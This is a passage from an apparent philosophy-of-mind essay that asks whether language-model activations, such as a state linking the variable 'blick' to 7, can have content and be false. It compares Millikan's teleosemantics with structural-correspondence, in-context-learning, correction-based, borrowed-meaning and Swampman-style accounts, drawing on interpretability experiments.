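Bee dances work the same way. If a bee dances "south" when the nectar is to the southeast, her dance has two conflicting jobs. Its form gives it the job of sending bees south, but the mechanism that produced it was supposed to send them southeast. The mapping rule for dances depends on their form, so the dance means that there is nectar to the south, which is false. The faulty state likewise means that blick is 4.

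Other products are too badly made to mean anything definite. If an exhausted bee cannot hold an angle as she dances, the watching bees may scatter in all directions. Her dance still has the function of sending them to the nectar, but it is malformed and does not correspond to any particular place, so it is neither true nor false.

Something like this may happen in long lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* reports that when the researchers copied in a signal for a position near the middle of a 20-pair list, the model's answers clustered around that position and became rarer with distance. Classifiers trained to recover a pair's position from the model's activations easily identified the first and last pairs, but the middle pairs overlapped, and more so in longer lists. The same pattern appeared at the listed words as well as at the end of the prompt, so the overlap is already present in the stored states.

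A blurred record of the tenth pair's position could be a malformed record of "tenth" or an accurate record of "around tenth". On Millikan's theory, the second description is better if training kept the rough signal because it narrowed the search, leaving sharper signals to pick out the exact pair. When the researchers made the position signal and one of the sharper signals point to the same item, the model consistently gave the right answer. All the signals should point to the same item in an ordinary run, so we can infer little from the blur about how often models make mistakes in normal use.

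### A true state that does not do its job

In *Biofunctions*, Millikan notes that items may also fail "through no abnormality of their own" because the background conditions that helped their ancestors are missing. An accurate bee dance in an empty hive brings in no nectar, but it is still true. Likewise, a state that correctly links blick to 7 is still true when a later step fetches 4.

*Mixing Mechanisms* reports an experiment that caused a failure of this kind. The model was given a list of objects and boxes and asked, for example, which box the medicine was in. Stopping the last token from drawing information from the word "medicine" in the question, in layers 11 to 16, reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%. Blocking the token after "medicine" as well reduced it to 8%. The list comes before the question, so the states at the list were the same as in an ordinary run, and the model still had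 the correct links between objects and boxes but could no longer use them.

In another experiment, they copied a pointer to the word "cod" into a run on a prompt that did not contain the word. The model did not answer "cod". It did when they copied the activations from one layer later, after the model had fetched the word. The copied pointer was not defective, but the new prompt contained nothing for it to point to.

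A wrong link and an unused link can both lead to the answer 4. We can often tell them apart by asking several questions after the same opening lines, since the states built from those lines will be identical each time. If "print(blick)" gives 4 but "print(blick + 1)" gives 8, the link to 7 is probably there and the model failed to use it for the first question. If every question gets an answer that treats blick as 4, the link is probably wrong. Even when the link is true, the step that fetches the wrong value may leave a false state at the end of the prompt, one that means something like *the answer is 4*.

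*Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald, 2024) shows how hard it is to classify errors from answers alone. The study gave 12 models sentences such as "A wug is a beaver. A dax is a gorilla." The models then had to attribute a property of beavers, such as having a flat tail, to the wug and not the dax. Guessing would be right half the time. The models had 1.5 to 13 billion weights and date from 2019 to 2024, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

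In one version, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "has a flat tail" after "a wug" and after "a dax". Most models were near chance without examples, but with up to six worked examples and instructions, many did about as well as on questions about beavers and gorillas themselves. In the other version, the model had to say which of the two had a flat tail, and many models followed the order of the names. If the first animal had been the right answer in all the examples, they tended to choose the first again, and some scored below chance when the second was right. Models further trained to follow instructions did better, but one of them preferred the first name even when the examples favoured the second.

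Both versions begin with the same two sentences, so the models probably linked the wug to beavers in both and did not use the link in the second. But Misra and colleagues measured only answers, so some models may never have formed the link. The examples also fitted two rules, one about animals and one about order, and a mechanism that continues patterns may have been doing what it was supposed to do when it picked up the rule about order. The model would then give a wrong answer because two mechanisms favoured different answers, although none of its states was false and neither mechanism had failed.

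### Prompts unlike the training data

In Millikan's sense, the Normal conditions for a mouse are the conditions that explain how earlier mice survived. They are not defined by what is average or familiar. If we threw every mouse except one into outer space, the average conditions for mice would change, but the Normal conditions for the remaining mouse would not. Similarly, a mechanism in a language model does not necessarily work abnormally when the prompt is unlike the training data.

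Many new situations still contain those conditions. Millikan says that the semicircular canals in our ears, which evolved on Earth, do not take on a new function when people walk on the moon, because they help us stay upright in a gravitational field of any strength. Our digestion does not take on a new function when we eat Fritos and drink Coke, either. Likewise, the novelty of the made-up name "blick" is harmless if the binding mechanism works for any name.

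We have to ask which conditions a mechanism's past successes depended on, and whether an odd prompt provides them. An induction circuit needs tokens to recur, and it helps prediction only if what followed a token before is likely to follow it again. In a long random walk over a grid of words, both conditions largely hold, so the trace that records "plane" at the position of "math" is an ordinary true state. If each word were instead drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, the trace would still be true, but it would not help the model predict anything.

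An odd prompt may also lack an adaptor. Suppose a prompt contains "blick" and "7" among hundreds of unrelated words, nothing in the text connects them, and the model links them anyway. Because the text gives blick no value, the mechanism has no adapted function of making any particular value the answer. But the state still belongs to the family of states that link names to values, and its form corresponds to blick being 7. It resembles the dance of a bee that has found no nectar. The state is false because the text does not make blick 7.

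The verdict "none" applies only when a state has no function. The evidence so far suggests that the map of the word grid is a by-product. If so, it has no function, so it cannot be false or malformed, and it does not fail when later steps don't use it.

### Conditioning and drugs

The wording "in some undefined degree" leaves unclear how far production may depart from the Normal way. Garson and Papineau discuss a real case of a large departure, the effect of addictive drugs on operant conditioning (learning from the consequences of behaviour).

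On the widely accepted account they use, conditioning works roughly as follows:

1. An animal does something that turns out better than expected.
2. Certain neurons release a burst of the chemical dopamine, which signals the unexpected reward.
3. The dopamine strengthens the synapses involved in the behaviour, so the animal is more likely to repeat it.

Drugs such as alcohol, nicotine and cocaine cause a large release of dopamine without any biological reward. The release strengthens the synapses that led to taking the drug, and the animal seeks more of it.

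Garson and Papineau think it is natural to say that the strengthened synapses have the function of leading the animal to the drug. They argue that this cannot be a derived function, because the conditioning system's function is to produce behaviour that has led to reward, and the drug bypasses reward. They attribute the function to a "rogue" selection mechanism, a by-product of the normal system, that selects whatever causes dopamine release. They think this mechanism also operates in normal learning, where we don't notice it because both systems select the same behaviour. If they are right, selection within an animal's lifetime can create functions that evolution did not design the animal to produce. They present this as a special case, and concede that in familiar cases derived functions give the same results as their own theory.

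Roloff's reply depends on Millikan allowing Normal explanations at different levels of detail. The most proximate explanation covers only how the device, the conditions around it and the laws of nature lead to the result. Here, dopamine reaches active synapses and strengthens them, as it always did. A less proximate explanation adds the usual source of those conditions, in this case an experience of reward. Drugs change only that source. Roloff concludes that the production of the strengthened synapses approximates to a Normal explanation, so they have derived functions after all.

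Roloff does not specify these functions in detail, but they must belong to the conditioning system itself. That system has the function of bringing the animal reward, so a drug habit would inherit this function and fail to perform it. On Garson and Papineau's account, the habit has the function of obtaining the drug and performs it very well. The two accounts are compatible, and Roloff says that nothing in the reply counts against functions that depend on persistence.

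### Nonsense that produces a link

The random walk looks a little like the drug case because its repetitions have an unusual origin. A phrase usually recurs in ordinary text because the writer has returned to the same person or topic, but words recur in the walk because a program picks neighbours at random. The immediate conditions are still the usual ones, and the traces keep their functions under Roloff's standard. Garson and Papineau's argument would not remove those functions either, because the induction circuit is supposed to favour whatever followed a word before, and it does so in the walk, which in this respect is more like junk food than cocaine.

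A closer parallel would be a string of nonsense characters found by trial and error. Suppose that adding it after "blick = 7" makes the model build the state it usually builds for "blick = 4". The later layers then process this state in the ordinary way, and the model prints 4. As with the drug, the last stages are Normal, but the conditions that trigger them have the wrong origin.

Under Roloff's standard, the model falsely represents blick as 4. On Garson and Papineau's view, the state has no derived function, because the binding mechanism is supposed to respond to what the text assigns. In the animal, they could appeal to a rogue selection mechanism instead, but a single run of a model does not retain some connections over others, because the weights stay the same. So on their view the state would have no function and no content. The dispute therefore matters more for language models than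 for drug habits, which have functions on either account.

Roloff's verdict seems better here. Designers of optical illusions also look for patterns that the visual system handles badly, and we say that viewers see something false, not that they see nothing. The nonsense string works similarly, by exploiting how the model makes links.

### Does the loose standard let in too much?

Almost anything arguably approximates to a Normal explanation in some degree, so a reasonable restriction is that production must approximate to the Normal way with respect to the feature that gives the state its content. When Feng and Steinhardt exchanged the tags on two countries, the model had still built most of each altered state itself. Without the restriction, the altered states might therefore qualify and falsely represent where Alice lives. With it, they would not qualify, because the relevant feature is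 the pairing, which came entirely from the researchers. The link caused by the nonsense string would still qualify, because the model's own mechanism made the pairing. This restriction goes beyond the wording of Millikan's rule, but it preserves the reason for having a loose rule, which is to allow for mistakes by the mechanism.

Even with this restriction, the standard stays vague. *Mixing Mechanisms* illustrates why a precise limit would be arbitrary. The researchers put gradually increasing amounts of filler, in sentences such as "this is a known fact", between the items of a list. At first the model retrieved items in much the same way, even when the text was ten times as long. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, the position signal had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first item. There was no particular length at which production stopped being Normal.

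Millikan accepts that derived functions have borderline cases, which she attributes to a partial failure of the producer. She advises describing the clear cases, noting how others gradually depart from them, and stopping there, because sharp definitions are of little use where nature has no sharp boundaries. This is a fair defence as long as the clear cases are clear. The ordinary link to 7, the mistaken link to 4 and the state built by random weights all seem clear.

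The loose standard also matters less than the objection assumes, because it determines only whether a state has a function. To be false, the state must also have a definite place in a system of representations that later steps use. A garbled state may have a function but lack such a place. If the standard were somewhat too generous, the main result would therefore be extra malformed states, which cannot be false.

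## Do other accounts of content handle these states better?

On Millikan's theory, the state that links blick to 7 has a function and a content. To get this result, we have to accept that training is a kind of selection and that products inherit functions from their producers, along with a rather vague standard for Normal production. Other accounts avoid some of these commitments. We can compare them by asking, for each account, why the state is about blick's value, what would make it false, and what else we would have to accept.

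### Learning inside a single context

Perhaps the state needs no inherited function because it gains one as the model learns from the prompt. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively argued for this in the 2023 version of their paper. Their example is a prompt that pairs some colour names with their RGB codes, then asks for the code of another colour. The right answer depends on what the colour is like. They thought the prompt could therefore give the model a task beyond predicting the next word, and that the model's states could misrepresent if they did not suit that task. Such functions would disappear at the end of the run, which they note is quite unlike the human case.

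The argument relies on two 2022 papers, one by von Oswald and colleagues and one by Dai and colleagues. Coelho Mollo and Millière took these to show that in-context learning is equivalent to a form of gradient descent. On this reading, a transformer can change its activations within one run to achieve an effect like that of a training step.

Suppose a learner has to predict a number y from a list of numbers x. It multiplies each number in x by a coefficient and adds up the results, which we can write as w·x. The prompt supplies examples, x₁ with y₁, x₂ with y₂ and so on. One step of gradient descent on the squared errors changes the coefficients as follows:

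new w = w + α × (sum over the examples of (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) × xᵢ)

Here α is the step size and yᵢ − w·xᵢ is the error on example i. If all the coefficients start at zero, then after one step the prediction for a new input x is

α × (sum over the examples of yᵢ × (xᵢ·x))

The product xᵢ·x measures how well the new input matches example i. The prediction therefore adds up the answers in the examples, giving more weight to the examples that match better. An attention head does something very similar, with the new input as its query, each xᵢ as a key and each yᵢ as the value to copy. (An ordinary head also rescales the matches so that they add up to 1.)

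The blick prompt fits this formula. Let (1, 0) stand for blick and (0, 1) for dax, and let α be 1. After one step the coefficients are (7, 4), so the prediction for blick is 7. But the same arithmetic describes looking up blick and copying the number stored with it. The "error" of 7 that the step corrects is measured from a starting prediction of zero, and a head that copies the 7 makes no such prediction.

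Critics of the gradient-descent claim point out that a single step on a problem like this is only a linear function of the examples' answers, which makes it hard to build a powerful learner this way. *In-context Learning* describes proofs, with explicit weights, that a transformer *can* carry out gradient descent. The proofs show how large a network is sufficient to implement the method, but they don't show that training would produce such a network, so they leave open whether real models do this.

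Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) argue for a more general equivalence in *Learning without training*. When a transformer processes a context, they say, the effect is like a temporary change to the weights of one of its layers. Suppose a weight of 2 multiplies an activation that the context raises from 3 to 4. The result is 8, which we would also get by leaving the activation at 3 and changing the weight to 2⅔. But we can redescribe any changed input as a changed weight in this way (unless the original input is zero), even in a network with random weights. The equivalence may help to explain how the model's behaviour changes, but it does not show that the change happened *because* of any success or failure.

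Some in-context processing might involve real correction. Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 2 and 2 with 4, and a model uses successive layers to estimate the multiplier. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent from zero gives estimates of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. Each estimate after the first depends on how far the previous one was from fitting the examples. If a model worked like this, the errors of its earlier states would shape its later ones. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention that, on some prominent theories, learning is enough to give a state a function without selection, and this could be the kind of case they have in mind. The blick prompt is not such a case, because a model that links blick to 7 when it first reads the line has not corrected an error.

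Trial and error within a long context is a better case. A model might choose repeatedly between two buttons, with each result recorded in the context, and come to press the second because it has worked before. A state that leads the model to press the second button then exists partly because pressing it had good results. This looks very much like conditioning in animals, except that the results are stored in the context rather than in synapses.

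Even here, the context may not create the function by itself. The model repeats what worked because its weights make it do so, and the weights come from training. Coelho Mollo and Millière lean this way in the later version of their paper. They treat pretraining as learning to learn, in which an outer loop adjusts the weights and an inner loop solves a new task within one run. They suggest that the inner loop selects activation patterns suited to the task. If the inner loop counts as learning only because the outer loop shaped it for that job, the state gets its function from a mechanism that training favoured, much as Millikan would say. If the inner loop counts as learning in its own right, a network with random weights that happened to work the same way would also give its states functions. But Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that such a network's states have any functions at the start.

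The in-context argument has also become less prominent. In a 2026 post looking back on the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière name fine-tuning as the main source of functions and text prediction as a possible one, but do not mention in-context learning.

A prompt may also state a standard, for instance by telling the model to answer truthfully. But this alone does not give the model's states the function of meeting that standard, just as a "keep off the grass" sign does not give a dog the function of keeping off the grass. The instruction can give them that function only if some process favours states that meet the standard, and in an ordinary run only the weights do this.

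### Are activations ever kept for what they do?

Garson's persistence functions do not require copying, so we might try to apply them directly to activations. This would require a population of states in which some outlast others because of their effects.

The states built from a prompt do not seem to compete to persist. The software that runs a transformer normally stores what attention needs from every earlier position until the run ends, whether or not the model uses it. The state that links dax to 4 therefore lasts exactly as long as the state that links blick to 7, though only the second contributes to the answer. The states do compete for attention, since a head's weights add up to 1 and giving more weight to one position leaves less for the others. But a state that gets little attention is still stored, although it has less influence.

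Within a single token position, a later layer may overwrite what an earlier layer wrote, so some information lasts through more layers than the rest. This is closer to retention, but the weights determine what survives before the model produces an answer, so the answer's success cannot affect which states were retained. If the weights tend to preserve useful information, that is because similar information was useful during training, which makes the function inherited again.

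Certain ways of running a model do keep some activations and delete others. Beam search, for example, extends several partial answers at once, keeps a fixed number of the most probable and discards the rest along with their activations. The partial answers compete for limited places, so they arguably form a population in Garson's sense. A state in a surviving answer might then gain the function of making that continuation probable. But all the partial answers share the prompt, so the state that links blick to 7 has no competitors.

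A coding system might instead write five versions of a program, run them all, and continue from the one that works. The activations behind that version could persist because they led to a working program, which would give them a function that concerns more than text. But they would gain this function only after the test, which is too late for our question of whether a state can be false when the model first builds and uses it. While the model was writing the program, they would have had no persistence function, so on this account they could not have been wrong about anything.

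We could drop the population requirement and say that any state has a function if it lasts because of its effects. But the hard rocks on the hillside would then have functions again, and the state for blick still would not, because it lasts regardless of its effects.

### Task functions and structural correspondence

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea first identifies the task a system performs, then the relations between its internal states and the world that explain its success. Iwan Williams applies this approach to language models in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the paper with the Warsaw example.

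A structural correspondence matches internal states with other things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. Williams's main biological example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of connections between cells mirrors the layout of the places. In some models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find a short route to a goal while the rat stands still.

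Such correspondences are very easy to find, so they cannot give content by themselves. Williams sets two conditions for a correspondence to count as exploited:

1. Processing inside the system is causally sensitive to the internal relation. The neurons in someone's brain may differ slightly in colour, and the differences might match some pattern in the surroundings, but nothing in the brain responds to them.
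2. The system's success at its tasks depends on how closely the internal relation matches the external one. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance mirror distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. Even if the frog's brain were sensitive to the first, the asteroids would not explain how it catches flies.

For the first condition, Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?". They found that adding a certain vector in some layers turned an activation that would lead to a country's name into one that led to its capital, and that the same vector worked for many countries. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so the mechanism was evidently more complicated than a single addition. Williams also distinguishes sensitivity to particular activations from sensitivity to *relations*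 between them, and a structural correspondence requires the latter.

The evidence on variable binding is better in this respect. Feng and Steinhardt swapped tags and showed that the model's answers depend on whether two tags match. If blick and 7 carry such tags, the relation "has a matching tag" corresponds to the relation "has this value", and the model uses the first to answer questions about the second.

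The second condition depends on what the model's tasks are. On Shea's account, tasks come from processes that stabilise a system's dispositions. Williams lists natural selection, contribution to the survival of an individual organism or system, and learning from feedback. A frog has a stable disposition to snap at small dark moving things because those things were usually food, so it succeeds when it catches food and fails when it catches a pellet. Training stabilises a model's dispositions in a similar way. It stabilised a disposition to answer with the value that the text assigned, which covers blick even though no process stabilised a disposition to answer "7" when asked about blick.

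On this account, the state is about blick's value because it has a place in a structure that the model exploits to perform a task. The state would be false if blick's tag matched the tag for 4. For ordinary prompts, the account gives the same verdicts as Millikan's without requiring that products inherit functions from their producers or that the binding state have a function of its own.

The two accounts seem to differ when something other than the model's own mechanism produces the state. When researchers swap the tags, the altered states still have a place in the exploited structure, so on Williams's conditions it is natural to say that the model now misrepresents who lives where. On Millikan's theory, the altered pairing has no function if we require the mechanism to have produced that pairing. This favors the structural account, because experimenters usually describe such a model as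 having false information. A defender of derived functions could reply that a forged entry in an account book is also false only because of how readers use the book. But this reply relies on the consumers and the mapping rule, and gives the producer almost no role.

The structural account has problems too. A prompt with two names and two numbers has very little structure to match, so the pattern of tags, taken alone, corresponds to many things. We get a definite content only if we treat the tags as a general code that the model uses across many contexts. Shea's approach then needs something like Millikan's mapping rule, which raises the same question of how far the rule extends to new cases. Shea's approach also depends on how we describe the task. Answering with the assigned value and predicting the next token require the same output on most prompts, so we have to use the training history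 to choose between them here as well.

The map of a grid of words does badly on the first condition, since nobody has clearly shown that later processing is sensitive to the map's arrangement as a whole. The hypothesis about place cells is that the rat uses relations between them to find a route it has not just travelled, which suggests the kind of use that is missing here.

### Content that depends on future correction

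Cameron Buckner has proposed a forward-looking theory in which a state's content depends on the learner's ability to detect and correct its own errors. Roughly, the state is about whatever those corrections would make it match better. Suppose a young bird eats a bitter caterpillar that looks like an edible one, and afterwards avoids caterpillars with its markings. This change suggests that the bird's earlier state was about edible caterpillars and that it had made a mistake. If the bird kept eating bitter caterpillars, there would be less reason to say so.

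This is attractive for new states because it depends on what would happen next, not on a history the state does not have. Suppose the model takes blick to be 7, runs the program, and gets 9. If it then rereads the code and finds a later line that sets blick to 9, it has treated its earlier state as an error. How it would respond to various results could help us choose between candidate contents such as *the text says blick is 7* and *the program will print 7*. The first is more plausible if the model would change its view of blick only when it found it had misread the text, and the second is more plausible if it would also change its view when the program printed something other than 7.

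However, the model makes the correction with new activations at later positions and leaves the mistaken activations at the original "7" unchanged. The next run starts from the same weights, so the model does not get better at representing such things in the future. On this theory, correction matters in animals because it brings that improvement. The theory suits a single question less well than a long session in which a model tests its work and adjusts.

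Many corrections also come from users, who may be wrong. If a user says "No, blick is 12", the model may accept this although the program sets blick to 7. The state would then be about whatever users insist on, unless we count only *proper* corrections. But to say which corrections are proper, we need a standard that does not come from the model's dispositions to correct. Training could provide one if, for example, it favoured accepting corrections because they tended to be right. A similar problem arises when a model never gets any feedback on blick. The content then has to depend on what the model would do if corrected, which may vary with the wording of the correction.

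### Meaning borrowed from people

Another approach starts with the words a model produces, whose meaning seems easier to explain. On one view, a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier, and its output has meaning because people's writing does. A photocopy of a letter means what the letter means, although the photocopier has no beliefs about it.

Language models also produce sentences that nobody has written before, but these could inherit their meaning from their parts. For example, a very simple program can produce text by choosing each word according to how often it followed the previous few in a collection of people's writing. Many of its sentences will be new, but their words and phrases come from people who used them with meaning.

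New names are harder to explain. Suppose a user gives a model ten years of sales records, and the model notices a dip every March, calls it "the Lent trough" and uses the name in the rest of the conversation. Nobody has used that name for that dip before, so it cannot take its reference from earlier use. One response is that the model intends the name to refer to the dip, but this means abandoning the view that the model is only a cultural technology. Another is that the name refers to nothing until the user takes it up, but that would be odd if the user understands the sentence in which the model introduces it.

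Blick is an easier case than the Lent trough, because the user introduced the name and the model only repeats it. Even if the model had written the program and invented the variable, the programming language would determine that "blick" stands for the value the program last assigned to it.

Philosophers disagree about how a model's words would get their reference. Steffen Koch argues that names in a model's output refer through chains of communication that link them to what the writers of the training data meant by those names. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's uses of names belong to such chains, but argues that the model's outputs can still have meaning and truth values, and that their reference comes from design intentions. Others appeal to a word's "natural history". On this view, "water" refers to H₂O because H₂O, and not some liquid that merely looks like it, is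 part of the word's history. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a term's natural history does not generally determine what it refers to, so we cannot infer so quickly that a model's words refer.

Grindrod's proposal to use Millikan's theory of *linguistic* content avoids some of this dispute. On that theory, a word belongs to a family of copies that has lasted because speakers and hearers both benefit from it. When a model prints "bridge", it produces another copy, whose function comes from the family, not from any intention of the model. The printed "blick" belongs to a tiny family that began a few lines earlier, but much older programming conventions explain how it works.

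All of these views concern words. The state that links blick to 7 is not a word in any language, people do not ordinarily read it, and it is not a copy of anything people have written. So the output's borrowed meaning does not directly apply to it.

Borrowed meaning explains well why the printed answer can be wrong, but it leaves open whether anything inside the model was wrong first. We can't settle this by saying that a state means whatever the sentence it leads to means, because a state may lead to no sentence or to several. The state that links dax to 4 may not lead to any sentence. The state that links blick to 7 may lead to "7", to "8" if the question is about blick + 1, or to "yes" if the question is whether blick is odd. To explain what these answers have in common, we would have to say that the state carries the value of blick, which is the claim we wanted to explain.

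Some people will be content to stop here. But if we do, we can distinguish a wrong link from a failure to use the right link only as two kinds of causal fault, even though one looks very much like misreading the program and the other like misremembering it.

### Two identical networks

In the later version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a language-model counterpart of Swampman, an untrained network whose random initial weights happen to match a trained network's exactly. Both networks build the same state from the blick prompt, and both print 7. On any theory that bases functions on history, the state represents blick's value in the trained network and represents nothing in the untrained one. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this, and on the theory described here, Millikan should too.

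A network with hand-written weights is not a good counterpart to Swampman, although people sometimes use one to state the objection. Such a network is possible in principle, and the recipes for weights in *In-context Learning* are a small example. But Millikan traces the functions of new tools to their makers' purposes, so if an engineer chose the weights to make the network keep track of variables, the binding mechanism would have that function and could pass a function on to its states. If the engineer copied the numbers from the trained network, the mechanism would be a copy of the trained one, as it is when a company installs a model on many machines. Only a network whose weights match by chance lacks a relevant history.

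The table shows what seems to follow from each account for the state that links blick to 7.

| Account | Trained network | Network designed by hand to track variables | Identical network with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived functions | Function from training | Function from the engineer's purposes | No function |
| Functions created in context | Function only if the model learns from the prompt | Same | Same |
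| Persistence functions of activations | None in an ordinary run | None | None |
| Task functions and structural correspondence | Content, because training stabilised the task | Content, if design can set the task | No content at first |
| Forward-looking content | Content, if the model would correct its errors | Same | Same |
| Borrowed meaning | Applies only to the printed answer | Applies only to the printed answer | Applies, at most, to the printed answer |

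The objection to the historical accounts is that they give content no part in explaining what a network does. We can predict everything either network will do from its weights and the prompt, and knowing its history adds nothing. A researcher who finds a pattern that carries blick's value can describe both networks in the same words, and it seems strange that the description is true of only one.

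A historical theorist can agree that the two networks share every present capacity, including the capacity to print the right answer, and reply that a function is meant to explain why a mechanism is there and what counts as its failing, not to be a further capacity. Many ordinary descriptions depend on history in the same way. Two patches of reddened skin can be identical although only one of them is sunburn, yet sunburn is still real and doctors still have reason to ask about sun exposure.

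The reply is stronger on mistakes. A second random network might consistently link each name to the value of the *next* name in the prompt, and so answer 4 when asked about blick. Nothing about this network makes linking names to their own values the rule it is supposed to follow, because it has no past in which doing so did any good. A trained network that linked names to the next value would be failing at something that explains why its mechanism exists. Anyone who wants to say that the random network gets blick wrong has to find the standard elsewhere.

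Non-historical theories base a state's function on the present or the future. Some define a trait's function by what it contributes to the system's survival or goals now. This works fairly well for animals, which have to keep themselves alive, and gives Swampman functions as soon as he appears. A language model has no comparable needs. We could use the goals of whoever is running it, but then the state's function would change with the user. A teacher who wanted examples of wrong answers would give the same mechanism the opposite function. Buckner's theory does better, since two identical networks would correct themselves in the same ways, but it is again difficult to decide which corrections are proper.

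A theorist could also assign whichever content makes best sense of the network's present behaviour. Both identical networks would then represent that blick is 7, and the second random network would represent the next name's value accurately instead of blick's value wrongly. This view is consistent and describes identical networks the same way. But the more readily we change the content to suit the behaviour, the less often a network can count as misrepresenting something, which is how the disjunction problem arose.

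In practice the random network would soon acquire a history, because someone would have to try it on some prompts to tell it apart from the useless ones. If its owner kept it because it answered them correctly, and deleted the others, it would have survived from a population because of its effects. On Garson's theory, its binding mechanism would then have a function, and the next state it built could inherit one. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about training, and think that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give the network functions. The state the network built for the first prompt would still have had none, which people find the hardest part of the historical view to accept.
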